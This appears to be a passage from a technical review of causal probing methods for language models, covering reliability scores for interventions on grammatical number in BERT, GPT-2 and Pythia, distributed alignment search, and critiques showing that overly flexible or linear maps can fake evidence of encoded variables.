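Canby and colleagues take these concerns seriously but find two gaps in the earlier evidence. The earlier experiments covered only linear erasure, so it was unclear whether flips and gradient edits had the same faults. They also tested whether a model could be trained to use the property after the edit, whereas causal probing is meant to show what a frozen model already uses.

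Their framework checks each edit with validation probes, which they train separately from the probe that guides the edit. One validation probe predicts the targeted property and another predicts a property that should stay the same. The experimenter applies both probes to the vector before and after the edit, and never trains them on edited vectors.

A validation probe could also rely on a correlated feature. To prevent this, Canby and colleagues dropped sentences from the probe's training data until the grammatical number of the subject was independent of the distractor's, while keeping the shares of singular and plural the same. They left the correlation in the training data for the probes that guide the edits, because researchers often can't control for it in practice. In a count of their test sentences, the distractor is plural after about 29% of plural subjects but only 14% of singular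 ones.

Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output for the targeted property is to the ideal output after the edit. The framework uses the total variation distance δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a counterfactual intervention, the ideal output P* gives the new value a probability of 1, and completeness is

c = 1 − δ(P_after, P*)

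If the property has two values, the score is the probability that the validation probe assigns to the new value. If it has more than two, the score is an average over all the values the edit could have introduced.

For erasure, the ideal output gives all k values the same probability. Since no distribution can be further than (k − 1)/k from that ideal, the formula rescales the distance:

c = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] δ(P_after, P*)

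For example, if the validation probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2.

Selectivity compares the validation probe's output for a non-targeted property before and after the edit:

s = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before)/m

m is the largest possible change, which occurs when all the probability moves to the value that was least likely before the edit. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. With several non-targeted properties, s is the average of their scores.

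Reliability is the harmonic mean of average completeness C and average selectivity S:

R = 2CS/(C + S)

An edit that changes nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness near 0, so its reliability is also near 0. The harmonic mean is less good at exposing an edit that destroys everything. Suppose both validation probes were certain before the edit and give each value a probability of 50% after it. Selectivity is then 0.5. As a counterfactual intervention, the edit has a completeness of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.5. As an erasure, it has a completeness of 1 and a reliability of 0.67. (These figures are arithmetic from the formulas, not results in the paper.)

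Canby and colleagues note that RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, evaluates interchange interventions in a broadly similar way.

### Results on BERT

Canby and colleagues targeted the grammatical number of the masked verb's subject, such as "boy" in "the boy with the keys MASK the door". The non-targeted property was the number of the distractor, a noun just before the mask that is the object of a preposition, such as "keys". They used 40% of their Wikipedia sentences to train the probes that guide the edits, 40% to train the validation probes and 20% for testing. Only about 50,000 of the 305,000 test sentences contain a distractor, so only those can affect the selectivity scores.

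They compared two linear erasers (INLP and RLACE), AlterRep, and three gradient edits based on nonlinear probes (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which combines several adversarial attacks). Each method has a setting that controls the edit's strength: the number of rounds or deleted directions for the erasers, α for AlterRep, and ε for the gradient edits. They tried up to 40 directions and 29 values of ε from 0.005 to 5, and reported results for each method at its most reliable setting.

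The third version of the paper gives these results for BERT's last layer.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

AlterRep is clearly the best of the three here. It made the validation probe assign a probability close to 1 to the new subject number, and it changed the distractor's number less than FGSM did. INLP changed the distractor's number little, but it did not bring the validation probe for subject number close to 50%.

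FGSM's selectivity is surprisingly low. An edit that only made the validation probe unsure about the distractor could not score below 0.5, so FGSM reversed the probe's prediction for the distractor in at least some sentences. The correlation in the training data may be the cause. An edit that always gave both nouns the target number would reverse the distractor's number in the 70% of sentences where the nouns match and leave it unchanged in the rest, giving a selectivity of 0.30.

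CALM also applied FGSM and PGD to BERT's last layer, so the low selectivity score makes it more likely that CALM's edits changed properties other than the intended relation. The score does not apply directly to CALM, because its probes took pairs of vectors as input and targeted different properties. CALM did not use validation probes to measure whether its edits changed other properties.

Canby and colleagues also measured how the last-layer edits affected BERT's choice of verb. Where their effect was strongest, the counterfactual methods reduced its accuracy to zero or nearly zero. General damage can't easily explain this, because a model that had lost all information about number would still often choose the correct form by chance. If it always chose the singular, it would be right about 70% of the time in these sentences. For BERT to be wrong almost every time, the edits must have given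 it the opposite information about number.

More complete edits had larger effects on the verb. The gradient edits, however, had their largest effect at a strength above the most reliable one, where completeness was almost perfect but selectivity was much lower. An experimenter who chose ε to maximize the effect on behaviour would therefore choose an edit that damages the distractor more than the most reliable edit does.

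Choosing the strength that maximizes reliability avoids this and is probably the framework's most practical use. An experimenter with validation probes can set the strength before looking at the model's output, whereas Davies and colleagues chose ε partly by its effect on predictions.

The ranking also depends on the layer. In the third version of the paper, gradient edits are the most reliable in BERT's layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

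### The published claim about nonlinear methods

In the abstract of their December 2025 paper, Canby and colleagues state that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable than linear interventions". This seems to conflict with the table for BERT, where a linear method does best.

The difference arises because the fourth version of Canby and colleagues' paper also gives results for GPT-2 and for Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Unlike BERT, these models predict the next token from the preceding text alone. The fourth version's abstract reports the same three findings as the published version's. The table shows the fourth version's reliability scores for the last layer of each model. The two larger Pythia models have scores for only three methods because of limited computing resources.

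| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

The BERT scores and the ranking by layer match those in the third version. Gradient edits beat every linear method in all layers of the other four models, so BERT's layers 10 to 12 are the only exception. "Almost always" is therefore accurate if we count models and layers. But many causal probing experiments edited the last layer of BERT, where gradient edits scored only slightly above 0.5, the score for a flip that leaves both validation probes undecided.

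The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity. All three nonlinear methods are counterfactual, while two of the three linear methods are erasers, so AlterRep is the fairest linear method to compare with the gradient edits. But AlterRep and the gradient edits differ in more than the type of probe. A gradient edit limits the change to each entry and works directly towards the target prediction, whereas AlterRep applies a fixed formula to every vector. Canby and colleagues used only nonlinear probes for their gradient edits, so the advantage may come from following a gradient, from the nonlinear probe, or from both.

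The validation probes are another possible source of bias. Canby and colleagues chose the most accurate probe for each property and layer, which was always a small neural network, the same kind of probe that guided the gradient edits. They therefore repeated the layer-by-layer comparison for BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes. The methods ranked in much the same order, although AlterRep's lead in BERT's later layers was smaller.

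This control also provides evidence about how the models encode number. Canby and colleagues suggest that middle layers may encode number less linearly than the last layer, which must make it available for the final prediction. In Pythia-160M, linear methods were indeed more reliable in the first and last layers than in the layers between. In GPT-2, however, INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable in the last layer, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

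If linear methods did worse only because they miss a nonlinear encoding, they should score better with linear validation probes, which can't detect most of that encoding either. But the ranking of methods hardly changed with linear probes. This isn't conclusive, because a linear edit may disturb a linear validation probe for the distractor more than it would disturb a nonlinear one, which would lower selectivity. Canby and colleagues give this as a reason for AlterRep's smaller lead. Still, the difference in reliability is only weak evidence that number is nonlinearly encoded, and they do not claim that it refutes the linear representation hypothesis.

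### Judging an erased vector

A validation probe learns from vectors the model computes for real sentences, in which the subject is always singular or plural. Erasure produces a vector that matches no such sentence, and the probe's training doesn't ensure that it will assign singular and plural a probability of 50% each.

Canby and colleagues defend this target by distinguishing a validation probe from a classifier meant to predict the right answer. A validation probe is meant to show what the model represents, and a model from which grammatical number has been fully erased should not represent either value as more likely. A classifier with no evidence, by contrast, should predict according to how common each value is.

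This is a reasonable goal, but a trained probe may not behave that way. About 70% of the subjects in its training data were singular, as in the full dataset. If the probe gave "singular" a 70% probability whenever evidence about number was missing, a perfect erasure would have a completeness of only 0.60 and a reliability of at most 0.75. INLP's score of 0.841 in Pythia-1.4B exceeds this limit, so the problem does not occur in every case.

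A projection can also move every vector to one side of the probe's boundary. Suppose singular vectors average (5, 5), plural vectors average (3, 3), and both groups scatter equally in all directions. INLP deletes the component along (1, 1) and moves both means to (0, 0), so the edited vectors contain no linear information about number. But the validation probe's boundary passes through (4, 4), halfway between the original means, and (0, 0) is far on the plural side. The probe therefore assigns nearly all its probability to plural for every subject, and completeness is close to 0. LEACE preserves the overall mean, so if the two groups are equally common, it would move both means to (4, 4) and have a completeness of 1.

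The low score for INLP would be correct in one sense, because a frozen model with the same boundary would treat every subject as plural, so the edit would have set a value instead of erasing one. But an edit that did nothing would get the same score, because the probe would still predict each subject's original number with certainty. The experimenter can tell these cases apart by checking whether the probe's predictions after the edit still depend on the original number.

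Canby and colleagues applied INLP and RLACE as plain projections and did not test LEACE or mean projection, so an effect like this may have contributed to the erasure methods' low scores. Their finding that erasure is less complete than counterfactual intervention is therefore less secure than their ranking of the counterfactual methods, which set the property to a value that real sentences have.

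### Edits that mislead both probes

A validation probe may make the same mistakes as the probe that guides a gradient edit if both are similar neural networks trained on the same kind of data from the same layer. Attacks on one image classifier often work on another for this reason. High completeness could then mean that the edit changed both probes' predictions without changing what the language model uses.

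Linear validation probes are only a partial safeguard, because an FGSM edit will also mislead them if the signs of the gradient often match those of the probes' weights.

The change in BERT's verb predictions is stronger evidence. If the edits had changed only the probes' outputs, BERT should have kept predicting the correct form, but it predicted the wrong one almost every time. So at least in the last layer, the gradient edits changed information that BERT uses.

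The researchers measured the effect on verbs only in the last layer, so the advantage of gradient edits in BERT's layers 1 to 9 is supported only by validation probes. Repeating the behavioural test in those layers would be inconclusive if the verb stayed the same, because later layers might copy number from the noun again, as they seem to in Lasri and colleagues' experiments.

The model's choice of verb is also a poor test of selectivity. A model that follows the grammar should ignore the number of the distractor "keys" when it chooses between "locks" and "lock", so damage to that number would not change its choice. The selectivity scores therefore depend on the validation probe even in the last layer.

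The probe for subject number may also be measuring the number of the verb BERT will predict. In the last layer, the vector at MASK determines the predicted verb, which almost always agrees with the subject. A probe that detected the verb's number would therefore be almost as accurate as one that detected the subject's. High completeness in this layer may show that an edit changed the verb form BERT would predict, which is closer to BERT's output than to its analysis of the sentence.

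### Extending the framework to relations

The study covers only two properties, each with two values, and neither is a lexical relation. Canby and colleagues deliberately chose a simple task so they could compare models that all solve it almost perfectly, and they recommend testing more properties with more values. Their selectivity score covers only properties for which someone has trained a validation probe. AlterRep's score of 0.72, for example, covers the grammatical number of one noun, but not tense or the topic of the sentence.

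*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the framework to a wider range of grammar. It compares its own method, HDMI, with AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, using the same source of Wikipedia sentences as the original study and a set of grammatical tasks called CausalGym. HDMI reached perfect completeness and was more reliable than the other methods, except on a task about reflexive pronouns, such as "himself" and "themselves", where FGSM was more selective. On subordinate clauses and cleft sentences ("it was the boy who..."), HDMI's reliability was competitive or better. As in the original study, perfect completeness means only that the validation probe assigned the new value a probability of 1.

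Even subject-verb agreement has a relational part that these scores miss. In "the boy with the keys MASK the door", an edit could make the vector encode "keys" as the subject. The validation probe for the subject's number would then predict "plural", and the one for the distractor's number would still predict "plural". Completeness and selectivity would both be 1, as if the edit had changed "boy" to "boys". Telling these two edits apart would require another validation probe that predicts which noun is the subject.

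Testing CALM's edits in this way would take considerably more work. Each of the 14 relations would need a validation probe, trained on data in which the relations are not correlated with each other. Making 14 yes-or-no properties fully independent would require data covering all 2¹⁴ (16,384) combinations, many of which would have no natural examples. One could make the relations independent only in pairs, but a validation probe might then still rely on combinations of the other relations.

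For some relations, even a perfect edit can't achieve a reliability of 1. Suppose the vector is (a, b), where a and b are the grammatical numbers of a noun and a verb. The targeted property is whether they agree, and the non-targeted properties are the number of each word. Suppose also that the validation probes are always right and certain before the edit. Flipping agreement requires reversing exactly one word's number. Selectivity is 0 for that word and 1 for the other, an average of 0.5, so reliability is at most 0.67. Erasing agreement by deleting the noun's number gives selectivities of 0.5 and 1, and a reliability of 0.86.

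The erasure scores higher than the flip, although each edit changed only one word and fully achieved its aim. A low reliability score for a relational edit may therefore result from the relation itself rather than from a poor method. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which word's number may change and measuring selectivity only on the other word and on properties that don't determine the relation.

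## How much flexibility an intervention can have and still count as evidence

Every check in causal probing depends on how powerful a probe the experimenter allows. A weak probe misses some encoded properties, such as agreement between two words, while a strong one may compute the property itself instead of detecting it in the model.

### The debate over probe complexity

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for overly powerful probes called a control task. They gave every word a random label, the same one each time the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. If a probe predicts part of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%, it could have learned part of speech by memorizing words too. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, which is unrelated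 to Canby and colleagues' measure of the same name.

A control task can detect a probe that memorizes labels, but not one that computes the property from other features. If the control task gives each noun-verb pair a random label, a probe with two hidden units is far too small to memorize thousands of them, so it would pass the test, even though it could compute agreement from the grammatical number of each word.

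In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the most accurate probe available. They treated probing as a way of estimating how much information a representation R contains about a property Z. Any probe gives a lower bound:

I(R; Z) ≥ H(Z) − the probe's expected cross-entropy loss

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing R. A more accurate probe usually has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound. For agreement between two words, the best linear probe gives a bound of 0 bits, while a small neural network gives the true value of 1 bit.

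We learn little about the model by measuring how much information R contains about Z. The model computes R from the sentence, so R can't contain more information about Z than the sentence does. If no two sentences share a representation, R contains exactly as much, in every layer and even in an untrained model.

Pimentel and colleagues suggested another criterion in 2022, namely that a probe should have the same architecture as the component of the model that reads the representation. Attention compares the vectors of two words, so their probe for syntax worked like an attention head. The probe could largely recover the syntax trees of sentences from BERT and similar models, but Pimentel and colleagues left open whether the models use this information. The criterion sets a sensible upper limit on the probe's flexibility, because the next component could read any property that such a probe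 can read if it had suitable weights. However, its actual weights may compute something else.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers never settled this debate. Interventions seemed to avoid it because the outcome depends on what the frozen model does with the edited vector, but the paper shows that the same trade-off returns when the intervention itself is flexible.

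### Interchange interventions on one pair of sentences

Their argument concerns interchange interventions, which take the new value of a property from a second input. Suppose we suspect that a model selects verb forms using an algorithm with a single variable, the subject's grammatical number. The model continues the base sentence, "The boy near the door", with "is" and the source sentence, "The boys near the door", with "are".

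1. Run the model on the source sentence, and save the vector at "boys" in some layer.
2. Run it on the base sentence up to the same layer, and replace part of the vector at "boy" with the same part of the saved vector.
3. Finish the forward pass, and check whether the model now predicts "are", as the algorithm would with its variable set to "plural".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which part to replace. It rotates the vector space, swaps one or more of the new coordinates, and rotates back. With a single coordinate, this amounts to choosing a direction w of length 1 and computing

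h′ = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base) w

For example, let w = (1, 1)/√2, and let the vectors be (3, 1) for "boy" and (−1, −2) for "boys". The edited vector is (−0.5, −2.5). AlterRep with α = 1 would give (−1, −3), which reverses the sign of the original component along w. The interchange takes this component from a real plural subject, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength. But it requires pairs of sentences for which the algorithm determines the right output, and the combined vector may still be unlike any that the model computes naturally.

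DAS uses gradient descent to find the rotation that makes the model's outputs after the swap best match the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the two outputs match. A linear probe for number also chooses a direction, but it is fitted to labels rather than to the model's outputs.

DAS has found a relation in a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs agree, meaning that both match or both differ. The hypothesized algorithm has one variable for whether the first two objects are the same and another for the last two. These variables could not be matched to groups of individual neurons, but a rotation was enough to find them. So a linear method can find a relation once the network has computed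 and stored it, just as LEACE can delete a stored product ab.

Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL benchmark in 2024 to test whether such methods can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. For example, after an edit that replaces Paris's country with Tokyo's, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give its original answers about the city's other attributes. RAVEL scores both requirements and averages the results. In tests on Llama2-7B, a version of DAS trained on both requirements at once performed best, ahead of methods that select individual neurons. Some of the combinations are contradictory, since a city in Japan cannot also be in Europe, so RAVEL has the same difficulty with dependent properties as an edit to agreement. It also treats a city's country as an attribute of the city, which avoids the problem of representing a pair.

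### A theorem about flexible maps

DAS normally uses a rotation, but the underlying theory, causal abstraction, allows any reversible map from the model's vectors to new coordinates. Sutter and colleagues prove that without further limits, this makes the test trivial. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
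- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task passes the test on any such network, because some set of reversible maps, one for each layer, makes the network's output match the algorithm's after every interchange.

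The proof is constructive. Since each input has its own vector, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from that vector, put the value in one coordinate, and keep the rest of the information in the others. After the swap, the inverse map sends the new combination of coordinates to a vector from which the network produces the required output. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists.

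Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable in practice. They prove that randomly initialized transformers almost surely satisfy the second if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory because a model's output layer may be unable to rank some words first.

The agreement example shows how a map can perform a computation that the model performs only in a later layer. Suppose a layer stores only the noun's number a and the verb's number b, each coded as +1 or −1, and the next layer multiplies them. A map that keeps b and reverses the sign of a whenever b is negative makes the first coordinate equal to ab for all four noun-verb pairs.

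In one test, the base is "boy lock", at (1, −1), and the source is "boy locks", at (1, 1). The map turns the base into (−1, −1) and leaves the source unchanged. Swapping in the source's first coordinate gives (1, −1), which the inverse map turns into (−1, −1), or "boys lock". The network's output correctly changes to agreement. The test succeeds for all 16 combinations of base and source, but this doesn't show that the layer stores agreement, because the map itself multiplied the two coordinates. With a rotation in place of this map, swapping one coordinate cannot succeed for all 16.

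*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Even if a detailed model and a simpler one agree under all corresponding interventions, their agreement does not necessarily show where the detailed model represents each of the simpler model's variables.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, which is a relation between words because it depends on which earlier name is repeated.

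The experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and swapped half of the coordinates in the middle layer. The nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks trained on a million interventions. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size, although such models cannot do the task. The theorem does not predict this result, because the untrained models don't satisfy its fifth assumption.

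The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every step, including before training. Linear maps followed the model's performance more closely and came near 100% only in the fully trained model.

An untrained model has no mechanism for identifying the recipient of the mango, so the map must have supplied one. High interchange accuracy with a flexible map is therefore poor evidence that the map matches the model's own encoding. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but may miss nonlinear encodings. Sutter and colleagues refer to this dilemma in their paper's title but offer no general solution.

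The maps had probably memorized a lot. The test set contained new sentences but many of the same names. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the trained version, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one still did fairly well.

The theorem's maps can also be hard to learn. In the task with two pairs of objects, the researchers tested an algorithm that merely copies the first object. Its interchange accuracy stayed near 50%, even with 1.28 million training examples. A map trained on 1,000 examples reached over 99% on those same examples.

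Geiger and colleagues agree that what an intervention shows depends entirely on which maps are allowed, and they think generalization and prediction are the most useful way to approach the question. They also wrote in 2025 that no one had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. If such variables are rare, allowing only linear maps would miss little.

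### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can fail too. They tried to make a language model look as if it used the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, with "man" taking "is" and "woman" taking "are", which no competent model of English does.

The trick is to read one direction and write to another. If DAS uses an invertible linear map instead of a rotation, swapping one coordinate gives

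h′ = h_base + [w·(h_source − h_base)] v

where w·v = 1. A rotation forces v to equal w, but a general linear map, like LEACE, does not.

Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. The second is positive for singular subjects and negative for plural ones, and it determines the verb. Both words are singular, so "man" is at (−1, 1) and "woman" at (1, 1). If an intervention reads a value with w = (1, −1) and changes it by moving the vector along v = (0, −1), swapping the value from "woman" into "man" gives (−1, −1), and the model predicts "are". The intervention has used gender to change the verb, although the model never connects the two. An intervention restricted to rotations cannot push the second entry below zero in this example.

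In Pythia-1b, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates had strong effects of this kind across layers. A rotation alone had some effect but was less consistent. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever some direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another direction steers the output.

Their second case is more worrying because the variable is plausible. A model that adds 27 and 64 might first compute whether to carry a one, which is relational because it depends on both final digits. The two-coordinate map seemed to find this variable in Llama3.1-8b. But deleting both coordinates only reduced addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted components, so this doesn't prove that the two directions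 are unused. The model may also represent the carry in some other way, perhaps nonlinearly.

A plot of the two coordinates can help identify a parasite feature. In both cases, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs.

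### What carries over to gradient edits

Gradient edits are less exposed to these problems because the probe learns only from labels, whereas each of the million interventions used to train a nonlinear map adjusted it towards the output the experimenter wanted. In an untrained model, a probe might still learn to distinguish ABAB from ABBA, since the vectors preserve the input. But there is no particular reason to expect an edit based on that probe to make the model produce the right name.

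A change in behaviour that the experimenter predicted is therefore better evidence when it follows a gradient edit than when it follows an equally flexible map trained on the output. The edits that made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time are a good example. CALM's competence score is weaker evidence because it counts any change in the model's prediction.

The theorem does not apply directly to a bounded gradient edit either. The theorem's maps can send a vector anywhere in the space, while FGSM and PGD can change each entry by at most ε. There may be no vector within that range that produces a given output.

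A flexible probe can still compute a property that the layer doesn't store. If an edit based on a probe for ab changes how the model judges agreement, the model depends on a, b or both, but the layer may not store agreement itself. The edit therefore isn't evidence that the probe found the model's encoding of the relation.

The model's output can also influence a gradient edit indirectly, because experimenters choose the layer, the step size and when to stop, sometimes after seeing how the predictions change. These few choices allow much less overfitting than training a neural network on the output, but they make an effect easier to find.

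*Parasite Features* speculates that a linear probe for one feature might happen to find a direction that steers an unrelated output. A gradient edit could have the same problem.

### Which restraints help

Limiting the size of the edit prevents the most extreme failures, in which a map turns a vector into one the model never computes. It is less effective against parasite features. In the example with "man" and "woman", the edit moved the vector by 2, no further than the distance between the two words. *Parasite Features* points out that such an edit may produce a vector that the model computes naturally for other inputs.

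Running the same procedure on a randomly initialized model is a good test for overly flexible maps. If it succeeds there, its success on the trained model is weak evidence. Comparing several stages of training is even more informative, although *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model. The random-model control would probably miss parasite features, because they rely on directions that steer the output, and an untrained model has not learned a direction for verb number.

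Testing on new inputs also helps if both the words and the sentences are new, but it mainly detects memorization. A probe that multiplies two grammatical numbers will work on unfamiliar nouns and verbs about as well as one that reads a stored product. The map that linked gender to verb number also worked on a held-out test set.

Agreement between probes is most useful when the probes are of different types. If edits based on a linear probe, a bilinear probe and a neural network all have the same effect, the result doesn't depend on one assumption about the encoding. However, if the probes share training data, all three may rely on the same feature that merely correlates with the relation. And when only a nonlinear probe can detect the relation, the linear probe's results will differ even if the nonlinear probe is right.

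The most direct control is to apply the same method to a relation that would not help the model make its predictions. Arora and colleagues had already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions in 2024, and the experiment on gender and verbs shows why such controls are needed. For CALM, an experimenter could invent a relation by pairing each prompt with an arbitrary word, train a probe on the pairs and edit BERT with the same ε. If this edit changed as many hypernymy predictions as the hypernymy edit did, the original effect would not be evidence that BERT uses hypernymy.
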